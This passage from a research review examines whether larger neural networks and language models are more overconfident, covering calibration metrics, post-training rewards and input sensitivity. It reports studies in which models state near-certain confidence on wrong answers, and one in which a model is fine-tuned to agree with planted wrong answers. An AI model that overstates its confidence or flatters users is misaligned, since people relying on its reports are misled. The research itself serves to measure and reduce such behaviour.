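Training methods changed as well. One of them, label smoothing, removes the incentive to enlarge the logits forever. Normally the target for the right class is 1, which a softmax only approaches as the logits go to infinity. With label smoothing of strength λ and K classes, the target becomes

1 − λ + λ/K

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues used label smoothing with λ = 0.05 in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). With 100 classes, the target probability for the correct class is then 0.9505, and any higher confidence increases the training loss. Of the model families that Minderer and colleagues examined, only EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was clearly underconfident, and it was also the only one trained with label smoothing.

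More data per class, different training, and architecture are thus all plausible reasons for the weaker trend in 2021. Neither study varied all of these separately from size, so the two studies don't show how much each contributed.

### Overconfidence without excess parameters

Guo and colleagues' explanation requires a network large enough to fit its whole training set. Bai and colleagues asked whether a model far too small to do this can also be overconfident. They studied logistic regression, which is in effect a one-layer neural network. It multiplies each of d input numbers by a weight, adds the results to get a logit z, and outputs the probability σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

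Their assumptions are favourable to the model. The inputs follow a standard normal distribution, and the labels really do come from a logistic model with some true weights w*, so the model has the right form. There are many more examples than weights. The fitting procedure minimises the usual loss, with no penalty on large weights. Bai and colleagues let the number of examples n and the number of weights d grow together at a fixed, small ratio d/n. They prove that, for every p between 0.5 and 1,

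p − P(Y = 1 | the model gives p) ≈ Cₚ · d/n, with Cₚ > 0

The fitted model is overconfident at every level of confidence. Ten times as much data per weight makes the gap between its confidence and its accuracy about ten times smaller, but doesn't remove it.

The reason is that the fitted weights ŵ, which partly reflect chance features of the sample, differ from the true weights in length and direction. Let θ be the angle between the two, and take all the inputs to which the model gives the logit z. Among these inputs, the true logit is normally distributed:

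mean = (‖w*‖ cos θ / ‖ŵ‖) · z

standard deviation = ‖w*‖ sin θ

The factor in front of z is less than 1, so the true logit is on average closer to zero than the model's. For positive logits, the spread of the true logit around its mean lowers the true probability further. The curve σ flattens as it rises, so a true logit above the mean raises the probability less than one equally far below the mean lowers it. Suppose the factor is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3. When the model gives a probability of 90%, its logit is 2.20. The true logit then averages 1.98, which corresponds to 87.8%, and the spread lowers the true probability to 87.5%.

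In simulations with 100 weights and between 400 and 10,000 examples, logistic regression was always overconfident, and more so with less data. Bai and colleagues also fitted it to 25,000 real pictures from five classes of CIFAR-10 and again found overconfidence. But overconfidence is not inevitable, even in this simple setting. A penalty on large weights generally reduces it, and Bai and colleagues constructed a replacement for σ that makes the model slightly underconfident when it gives probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51.

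Excess parameters are therefore not the only cause of overconfidence, but size still matters in the theorem because the gap grows with the number of weights per example. If neural networks behave similarly, which the theorem doesn't show, enlarging a network on fixed data would make it more overconfident, while enlarging the network and the data in proportion would not. In the proof, the model is overconfident because its logit changes too much as the input moves along the fitted direction, not because it is insensitive to the input.

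### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) also found that overconfidence increased with size in very small image classifiers, though not across the whole range of sizes. In one of the two designs it tested, a network with 22,000 parameters had an accuracy of 42% and an ECE of 0.013, because its confidence was low on most images. At 1.2 million parameters, accuracy was 72%, mean confidence 83% and ECE 0.110, but ECE fell again in larger networks. In the other design, ECE rose sharply at the largest size although accuracy barely changed, as one would expect if only the logits had grown.

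The strongest ImageNet classifiers now tend to be underconfident. Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.094 for ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network with 86.2% accuracy, and 0.038 for a ViT with 81.8%. ConvNeXt's error was mostly underconfidence, and temperature scaling cut its ECE to 0.016. They tested six models, each at one size, so their results can't show a trend with size. But the results show that a highly accurate network need not be overconfident, and they contradict the 2021 finding that the most accurate models are also among the best calibrated.

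Underconfidence can also make a model look robust. Under distribution shift, confidence rises relative to accuracy, which may lower the ECE of an initially underconfident model by offsetting its underconfidence. On a newer set of ImageNet-style pictures, ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the three newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the three older ones. Temperature scaling can undo this accidental benefit. For EVA, another of the newer models, fitting the temperature on clean images raised ECE by 0.034 on the most heavily damaged images.

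When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of these networks on medical images, the unusual pattern disappeared, and ECE again rose along with the error rate as the images got worse. They take this as a sign that the ImageNet results came from extensive pretraining on similar pictures, not from the architecture. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms and satellite images. Models that started from a large pretrained network were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted images. Minderer and colleagues had found that the amount of pretraining data had little effect, but all of their BiT models learned from at least 1.3 million images, while some of the eight tasks offer fewer than 40,000.

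Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, still tend to be overconfident, and size doesn't reliably improve or worsen their calibration. *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) compared models of different sizes within the same families on medical questions. As size increased, calibration error, measured by a version of ECE with equally filled bins, fell in 8 of 15 comparisons and rose in 7. The average change was −0.002 from about 2 billion to 7 or 8 billion parameters, and +0.022 from there to 30 billion or more. Larger models were usually more accurate, but the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed large at every size, so their confidence must have risen by roughly as much as their accuracy.

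Some of this overconfidence may arise only when a model puts its confidence into words. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* found a gap between internal and stated confidence on clean images, and the gap also appeared on damaged ones.

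## Model size, post-training and overconfidence in language models

Early results on language models went against premise C. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. All four were trained on 850 billion tokens of text, so the comparison isolates size better than most later ones. The questions were multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. Every option had a letter, so each answer was a single token. ECE fell as the models got larger, and fell further when the prompt included a few solved examples.

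The result depended on the question format. The prompt had to list the options before the model chose one, because otherwise different wordings of the same answer would have split its probability. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse. However, *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) cites a 2023 evaluation that found language models almost always overconfident on a wide range of classification tasks.

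Rising accuracy could explain some of the improvement with size, as it did in Shen's Qwen2.5 series, but a comparison by Kadavath and colleagues suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. They found no noticeable correlation between accuracy and ECE across the BIG-Bench tasks. If the models had been equally confident on every task, ECE would have been much higher on the tasks with low accuracy, so they must have been less confident on those tasks. The comparison is between tasks, not model sizes, so accuracy may still account for part of the trend.

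Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The predicted probability rose when the prompt contained a relevant source or a useful hint for a maths problem, so this form of confidence responded to the input. The predictions were still informative but poorly calibrated on types of task not included in this training.

A few of the models in the same study had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. These models looked miscalibrated, although adjusting the temperature corrected most of this. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 documented a similar problem in a much stronger model. According to Matta and colleagues' summary of the result, RLHF left GPT-4 less well calibrated than its base model.

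GPT-4 was better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right only 55% of the time. The paper suggests that calibration may improve with scale, but the two models differ in much more than size, and OpenAI has not published how large GPT-4 is.

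Later work has found a weaker trend. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) cites four earlier papers in which larger models were better calibrated. Its own measures of how confidence responds to changes in wording improved only mildly with size, and the trend often depended on the model and on how confidence was obtained. Nakkiran and colleagues grouped base models' answers by meaning and found that even models with fewer than 1 billion parameters were well calibrated, with no significant effect of size. Small models may have struggled with the lettered format that Kadavath and colleagues used, though neither study tests this. None of these comparisons found that larger base models were more overconfident.

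### Stated confidence at different sizes

Most users of a language model see only its text, and the confidence stated there behaves differently. In the post-trained models that Shen tested, the median stated confidence stayed between 0.80 and 1.00 at every size, so calibration error fell only when accuracy rose.

The pattern is especially clear on TruthfulQA, where even the largest models made many mistakes. Shen first had to repair the test. In the version used, the correct option came first in all 817 questions, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%. After shuffling the options, Shen obtained these results for Qwen2.5:

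| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.855 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.841 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.979 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.903 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.914 | 0.629 |

If a model is overconfident in every bin, its accuracy plus ECE equals its mean confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on mean confidence. Here the sum fluctuates between 0.84 and 0.98, while accuracy more than triples.

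The gap between confidence and accuracy narrows as the models get larger, so they are not becoming more overconfident. They also show little growth in self-knowledge, which would lead them to state lower confidence on the questions they get wrong. The 14-billion-parameter model got about a fifth of these questions wrong, and its AUROC of 0.629 means that its stated confidence only weakly distinguished those from the ones it got right. AUROC rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, so larger models may have gained a little self-knowledge, but in the three Llama models it stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 on both question sets.

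Shen also tried to correct the stated numbers with temperature scaling. A stated number has no logits behind it that a user can see, so Shen converted each confidence c to log-odds, divided by T and converted back:

corrected confidence = σ(ln(c/(1 − c))/T)

No single temperature suited both question sets, even for the same model. The last column shows how each temperature changes a stated confidence of 95%.

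| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE before | Best T | 95% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.97 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthfulQA | 69.2% | 0.211 | 8.94 | 58% |
| Gemma 3 4B | ARC-Challenge | 72.6% | 0.224 | 3.24 | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | TruthfulQA | 41.2% | 0.541 | 57.8 | 51% |

Gemma's accuracy was 31 points lower on TruthfulQA than on ARC-Challenge, and its ECE was 32 points higher. This is consistent with its stated confidence barely changing on the harder questions.

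Temperature scaling can lower a confidence above 50% toward 50% but never below it. Shen proves that it therefore cannot calibrate a model that always claims more than 50% confidence and is right less than half the time. In 8 of the 22 combinations of model and question set, the best temperature was 100, the upper limit of the search range. Platt scaling, which adds a constant to the log-odds as well as rescaling them, can lower confidence below 50%. On ARC-Challenge, it cut the ECE of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 0.687 to 0.030, compared with 0.262 for temperature scaling. Platt scaling left AUROC unchanged.

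The weak signal matters to anyone who lets a model answer on its own whenever its confidence exceeds a threshold. Shen chose thresholds on ARC-Challenge meant to keep the error rate within 20%, then used them on TruthfulQA. Llama 3.1 8B still answered 96% of the questions and got about half of those wrong. Qwen2.5-14B exceeded the limit by only 1.3 points, but this was due to its accuracy, since the threshold let it answer nearly all the questions.

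*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which post-trained models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. It adds that the spread of the models' output probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than their stated confidence does.

A network that always states the same confidence may still treat questions differently internally. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for two directions in activation space, one that tracks whether an answer is correct and one that tracks the confidence the model states. The first was well calibrated, but the two were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. Shifting the activations so that the stated confidence followed the internal signal improved calibration by a factor of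 4 to 7. At least in these models, the network contained information about likely errors that the stated confidence didn't reflect.

### Too much uncertainty in long texts

A language model can also be too sure or too unsure about which text comes next, whether or not the text contains a checkable answer. Cao and colleagues measured this with two averages:

entropy H = average of −log p̂(text) over text that the model generates

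log loss L = average of −log p̂(text) over text that people wrote

Here p̂(text) is the probability that the model gives the text. The entropy H measures how uncertain the model is while it writes, and the log loss L measures how badly it predicts human writing. A model is entropy calibrated if H = L. It is underconfident if H is larger than L and overconfident if H is smaller.

Suppose a model gives every token of a human text a probability of 1/8, so its log loss is 3 bits per token. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 32 tokens at each step when generating its own text, its entropy is 5 bits per token, which is 2 bits too high. If it splits its probability evenly between two tokens, its entropy is 1 bit per token, which is 2 bits too low. The generated text tends to be incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

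Cao and colleagues tested 19 base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems for up to 1,024 tokens, with 5,000 examples of each kind. Log loss on the human texts stayed level or fell slightly from beginning to end, while entropy on the models' own texts kept rising. A model generates each token based on the text so far, including its own earlier tokens, so one odd token makes the next more likely to be odd.

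To measure the effect of size, Cao and colleagues fitted a power law, in which the error H − L is proportional to the number of parameters raised to some exponent. An exponent of 0 means size makes no difference, and a negative exponent means the error shrinks as models grow.

| Model families | Kind of text | Exponent | Error left after a tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Pythia | Articles and stories | about 0 | about 100% |
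| Llama 2, Pythia | Code | about −0.2 | 63% |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Articles and stories | about −0.13 | 74% |
| Llama 3, Qwen2.5 | Code | about −0.35 | 45% |

They explain the difference between prose and code with a simple model of rare words. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common token is proportional to 1/i^α, and that a text derails whenever the model produces a token it saw only once in training. After m training tokens, the probability of producing such a token is proportional to

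m^(1/α − 1)

For code, α is about 1.5, so the exponent is −0.33. For ordinary prose, α is close to 1, so the exponent is near 0. More training text teaches the model the old rare words but also introduces new ones, so the chance of derailing hardly falls. The predicted exponents are fairly close to the measured ones, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the relationship. They also suspect that the newer families do better because their training data changed, but only Pythia, of the four families, has public training details.

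For premise C, the direction of the error matters more than the exponents. These base models have too much entropy at every size, so they are underconfident. Because the error scales slowly, larger models remain almost as underconfident in long prose as smaller ones.

Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, a form of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, made models less uncertain (lower entropy) but worse at predicting human text (higher log loss). After tuning, the largest models had too little entropy. In the Qwen2.5 family, entropy fell more in larger models, but this pattern did not hold reliably in other families. If it did, larger assistants could be more overconfident than smaller ones even though their base models were not.

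### How post-training can create overconfidence

A base model's training rewards honest probabilities. Suppose that, among many questions a model cannot tell apart, the right answer is A in 70% of cases and B in 30%. If the model gives A the probability q, its average log loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

This is lowest at q = 0.7, where confidence equals accuracy. A loss with this property is called proper. Now suppose that the developer trains the model with a reward of 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The model answers A with probability q, so its average reward is

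0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, where the model always answers A with 100% confidence and 70% accuracy. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, so the probabilities may stop short of 1, but the reward still pushes them toward it. The argument applies to a network of any size and doesn't require the network to ignore differences between inputs that it could previously detect.

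This also helps explain why Kadavath and colleagues could correct most of the miscalibration with a temperature adjustment. If RLHF mainly exaggerates the base model's existing differences in probability between answers, dividing the logits by a number above 1 reverses much of the effect.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model to test how the training loss affects calibration. The first was the base model. The second was also trained to imitate example answers, using the same proper loss as the original training. The third received both that training and direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones and does not use a proper loss. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. Size can't explain the difference, because all three models are the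 same size. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) also found that DPO produced the worst calibration of the methods it compared, and that further fine-tuning could improve calibration.

The chat format may also contribute to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares a base model with an instruction-tuned one, and tests the latter with and without chat markers, to separate the effect of the format from that of the training. Kadavath and colleagues had already noticed that models tend to find their own answers more plausible, so some of this bias probably existed before post-training.

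Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace part of the problem to the way developers score their models. Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a guess has probability p of being right, its expected score is p, while abstaining always scores 0. Guessing is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even if it is only 1%. If a wrong answer cost 3 points, the expected score of a guess would be

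p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

With a large enough penalty for wrong answers, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when the model was more than 75% confident. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because a model that guesses when unsure will otherwise keep outranking an equally capable one that expresses uncertainty.

Kalai and colleagues separate this from the question of why models make mistakes in the first place. Some facts, such as a little-known person's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. Such a model can still be well calibrated if it spreads its probability over many dates. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", it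 gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The disagreement showed that the model was uncertain, although each reply on its own read as if the model knew the date.

This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues themselves cite studies in which post-training with RLHF and DPO reduced some kinds of false statement. Whether a model becomes more overconfident should depend on what the developer rewards.

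Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, tested this by training two post-trained models with different rewards. The models answered questions and stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. One reward counted only correctness. Another also gave a bonus for being right with a confidence above 5 or wrong with a confidence of 5 or less, and a penalty in the opposite cases. A further term depended on whether the original model had been able to answer the question. The figures are averages over three sets of text questions:

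| Model | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | No further training | 54.9% | 0.337 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Correctness only | 65.3% | 0.300 | 0.550 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Correctness and calibration | 64.5% | 0.107 | 0.696 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | No further training | 43.9% | 0.276 | 0.569 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Correctness only | 48.9% | 0.380 | 0.549 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Correctness and calibration | 50.1% | 0.159 | 0.691 |

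Rewarding only correctness increased ECE in one model and slightly reduced it in the other, Qwen. But Qwen's accuracy rose by 10 points while its ECE fell by less than 4, which suggests that its stated confidence rose too. Including calibration in the reward cut ECE to less than half of the correctness-only value in both models, at about the same accuracy. It also improved AUROC, which temperature scaling cannot do.

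A badly chosen calibration reward can make a model less accurate. When Yang and colleagues rewarded the Llama model only for a good Brier score, its ECE fell to 0.081, but its accuracy also fell sharply, to 23.3%. A model can earn such a reward by giving wrong answers with low confidence.

### Two weaker experiments on post-training

Matta and colleagues report mixed effects of preference training from a comparison of Llama 3.1 70B with Nemotron, a version that had received additional RLHF. They measured confidence by agreement among 16 answers. Root-mean-square calibration error was 0.365 for Llama and 0.325 for Nemotron, so confidence matched accuracy slightly better after the additional training. However, AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which means that confidence became no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

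There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the starting model was probably already post-trained, because its scores are identical to those that Matta and colleagues list for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and all nine models in their wider comparison are instruction-tuned or reasoning models. If so, the experiment shows the effect of more preference training, not of preference training itself. Second, the sample is small. With 200 questions, and the 16 answers to each counted as one observation, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.04, so chance could explain some or even all of a 0.09 drop.

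Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, tried to make a model overconfident by teaching it to flatter. Qwen3-8B received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. Sahoo then measured calibration on 1,000 MMLU questions:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
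|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Trained on correct trivia answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The 0.006 difference from the original model is not statistically significant (p = 0.38), nor is the difference from the version trained on correct answers (p = 0.41). The "collapse" in the title did not happen. After further correction of the probabilities, the flattering model had a lower ECE than the original, 0.042 compared with 0.060.

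The experiment doesn't show that flattery is harmless to calibration either. Sahoo describes the starting model as instruction-tuned, though the paper also calls it the base model. Before training began, it already corrected the planted error in two of three sample conversations. The reward encouraged confident wording, but Sahoo measured the probabilities of the answer letters, so training may have changed what the model writes in a conversation without much effect on those probabilities.

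### Hard questions, reasoning and the strongest models

SimpleQA is hard enough for overconfidence to show even in large models. Matta and colleagues tested several post-trained models on 200 of its questions. Both error columns give root-mean-square calibration error:

| Model | Error of stated confidence | Error of agreement | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.638 | 0.271 | 0.558 |
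| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.431 | 0.365 | 0.591 |
| Gemma 3n E4B (about 4 billion) | 0.944 | 0.480 | 0.572 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.944 | 0.507 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.806 | 0.207 | 0.737 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (size unpublished) | 0.817 | 0.318 | 0.617 |

Neither measure shows a consistent effect of size. The larger Llama model had a smaller calibration error in its stated confidence but a larger one in its agreement. Both Gemma models had an error of 0.944 in stated confidence, which on questions this hard means they were nearly certain and nearly always wrong. Agreement separated right from wrong answers better in the larger Gemma model, even though its calibration was no better. The models in each pair also come from different releases, so the comparison doesn't isolate size, and with only 200 questions spread over 20 bins, chance could have a large effect on the measured errors.

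Reasoning models complicate calibration further because they write out intermediate steps before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model is calibrated when it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts to write. Long reasoning can make that harder, so they predict that it can break calibration. Matta and colleagues found that the calibration error of Llama 3 8B Instruct, measured by agreement, fell from 0.271 to 0.212 when they asked it to think step by step. The prediction and the result are compatible, since reasoning could disturb a well-calibrated base model and still help a post-trained model that is already overconfident.

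Most of the evidence on the strongest commercial models comes from the confidence they state. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 frontier models for their confidence and scored it with the Brier score, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy scored worse than random guessing with correctly stated confidence. For example, on questions with four options, someone who guesses at random and always claims 25% confidence has an average Brier score of 0.19, while a model that is right 75% of the time and always claims 100% scores 0.25.

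Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident in Dai and Wang's test, often claiming complete confidence. Calibration error is a central measure in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and Matta and colleagues cite the exam as evidence that overconfidence varies by subject. Developers now publish little about how well calibrated their models are, although OpenAI reported calibration results for GPT-4.

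None of this can isolate the effect of size, because parameter counts are mostly secret and new releases usually also differ in data, post-training and amount of reasoning. Even if each new model were more overconfident than the last, size would be only one of several possible causes. The experiments at fixed size show that changing the reward alone can more than halve calibration error.

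## How strongly larger models respond to changes in their input

Even if size doesn't reliably make networks overconfident, it might still make them less responsive to their inputs, as stated in premise A. To test this, researchers can change an input and measure how far the output moves in networks of different sizes. The hard part is choosing the change, because a new fact in a passage should alter the answer, but a slightly brighter pixel or a typing error should not.

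### The Jacobian

For inputs made of numbers, such as pixel values, the standard tool is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output changes with each input:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ

Row i belongs to output i, and column j to input j. To reduce the table to one number, researchers usually take its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

‖J‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ²)

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, cat and dog. Its logit for cat is 4x₁ + x₂, and its logit for dog is always 0. The Jacobian of the logits has the rows (4, 1) and (0, 0), so its norm is √17, or about 4.12, for every input. The Jacobian of the probabilities varies with the input. If p is the probability of cat, then p changes at the rate 4p(1 − p) with x₁ and p(1 − p) with x₂, and the probability of dog changes at the same rates in the opposite direction.

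| Input (x₁, x₂) | Probability of cat | Its rate of change with x₁ | Its rate of change with x₂ | Norm, probabilities | Norm, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 1.46 | 4.12 |
| (1, 0) | 0.982 | 0.071 | 0.018 | 0.10 | 4.12 |

The probabilities respond 14 times less at the second input than at the first, although the logits respond equally at both. A low norm for the probabilities can therefore result from high confidence, so it matters whether a study uses the norm for the probabilities or the one for the logits.

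The Jacobian norm measures a network's average response to small random changes in its input. If every input receives random noise with a small variance ε, the expected squared change in the output is about ε‖J‖². Nearly all such noise is irrelevant to what a photograph shows, so a low norm is usually a good sign. But the norm doesn't measure whether a classifier's output would change if a dog replaced a cat in the photograph.

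### Jacobian norms, size and generalization

*Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks* (Novak, Bahri and colleagues, 2018) measured the Jacobian norm of the probabilities in thousands of image classifiers. All were fully connected (each unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer), with up to 65 layers and up to 65,536 units per layer. Nearly all the networks compared classified every training image correctly, so they differed only in accuracy on new images. On all four image datasets, networks with a lower average norm tended to have a smaller generalization gap (the difference between training and test accuracy).

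Novak and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one respect. Training on correct labels instead of random ones improved generalization and lowered the norm. So did adding shifted copies of the training images, using the ReLU activation function, and updating the parameters after small batches of images instead of the full set.

Larger networks also tended to generalize better. Among 2,160 networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly, the one that generalized best had the most parameters, roughly 10,000 times as many as the smallest network able to fit the data. These two results don't show that larger networks generalize better because they are less sensitive. Even if size and a low Jacobian norm each had a correlation of 0.7 with generalization, their correlation with each other could be zero. The study's main comparisons relate size and the norm each to generalization,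 not to each other.

Novak and colleagues also used a second measure in the same study. A ReLU network is linear within small regions of its input space, so they slid each image sideways and counted how many times it crossed from one region to another. The count depended heavily on the number of neurons, so it was no use on its own for comparing networks of different sizes.

Sensitivity also depends on where it is measured, and trained networks are least sensitive near inputs like their training data. When Novak and colleagues moved an input along an ellipse through three training images of handwritten digits, the norm dropped sharply near each image. It stayed uniform along random ellipses, which were far from any real image.

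Among individual test images, those with the highest norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified ones. The two-input classifier shows how a misclassified image can have a low norm. If a picture of a dog has the inputs (1, 0), the classifier labels it a cat with 98% confidence, and the norm is as low as for a picture of a cat.

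At most, these experiments support the harmless version of premise A, in which better networks ignore small disturbances to an image. Novak and colleagues warn against extending the finding to tasks such as weather forecasting, where small changes in the input may change the right answer.

### The law of robustness

There is a theoretical reason why larger networks can afford to be less sensitive. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, work with the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. The Jacobian norm averages over directions around particular inputs, whereas L is the worst case anywhere. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training examples, each consisting of d numbers, and suppose it fits them more closely than the noise in the labels warrants. Leaving out logarithmic factors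 and a term for how close the fit is, they prove that

L ≥ √(nd/p)

A network with 10,000 parameters may be able to fit 10,000 examples of 100 numbers each, but its L is at least about 10. Lowering that minimum to about 1 takes a million parameters. In general, fitting n examples of d numbers each takes about n parameters, and fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The proof starts from isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small L has nearly the same value for almost all inputs. Now let the labels be +1 or −1 at random. A function that is nearly constant can't be close to +1 for many inputs and close to −1 for many others, and for at least one of the two labels the probability of a match is at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that a given function fits all n labels is then at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters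 can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

exp(p) · exp(−nd/L²)

This is tiny unless p is at least about nd/L², and solving for L gives the law.

The law limits what small networks can do, but it doesn't predict that large ones will be smooth. Bubeck and Sellke show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough to fit the data smoothly, with a gentle bump at each training point. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a solution.

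They also compare the law with real data, in a discussion they call highly speculative. The MNIST collection has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, but the images vary in far fewer independent ways. For an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments on classifiers trained to withstand deliberate disturbances, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks researchers were training for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to 1 billion.

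The law covers only networks whose training error falls below the noise level in the data, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training earlier could avoid its conclusion. Large language models typically see most of their training text only once or a few times, so the law probably has little bearing on them.

Isoperimetry also matters. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), on the order of n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on data in general. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, cite a limit for arbitrary data, under which L must be at least of order n^(1/d). This limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and it is very weak in high dimensions. For example, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, n^(1/d) is 1.01.

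A smooth fit to the training set doesn't guarantee robust answers on new data either. Bubeck and Sellke left the relation between the two as an open problem, and More and colleagues have worked on part of it. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, R the squared error on the training set and ρ the size of the disturbance. They prove that the worst-case error under disturbance is higher on new data than on the training set by at least

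σ² − (√R + Lρ)²

For a network that fits its training set perfectly, the difference is at least 0.03 when σ² = 0.04, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1. This minimum is larger for a smoother network, because its answers on the training examples stay closer to perfect when the inputs are disturbed, but it still can't predict the noise in new labels. A network that is steady around its training examples can therefore look more reliable than it is.

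### Changes to a text

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. One can compute a Jacobian with respect to a model's embeddings, but a tiny change to a word's embedding generally doesn't produce the embedding of another word. Researchers instead rewrite the text and compare the model's answers. For example, they might start with a passage stating that a museum opened in 1974 and ask the model for the year.

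| Change | Example | What should happen | A weak response is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "In what year did the museum open?" becomes "When did the museum first open its doors?" | Same answer | Good |
| Typing errors | "In waht year did the musuem open?" | Same answer | Good |
| Changed fact | The passage now gives 1984 | New answer | Bad |
| Reversed labels | In a different task, the examples in the prompt label good reviews "negative" and bad ones "positive" | The model reverses its labels too | Bad |

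As with the altered car problem, only a weak response to changes that alter the right answer would support the pessimistic view.

### Paraphrases

Matta and colleagues report a clear trend across nine models for smaller ones to be more sensitive to subtle changes in the prompt. They support this with the finding that 16 answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model contained 40% more varied word sequences than 16 from a 70-billion-parameter one. This measures variety among repeated samples, which random token choice produces even when the prompt stays the same.

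They also tested rewording directly by measuring how much each model's confidence varied between several equivalent phrasings of each of 35 facts. The results in the Llama family suggest the opposite of the earlier finding.

| Model | Variation in agreement among samples | Variation in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.252 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.280 | 0.545 |
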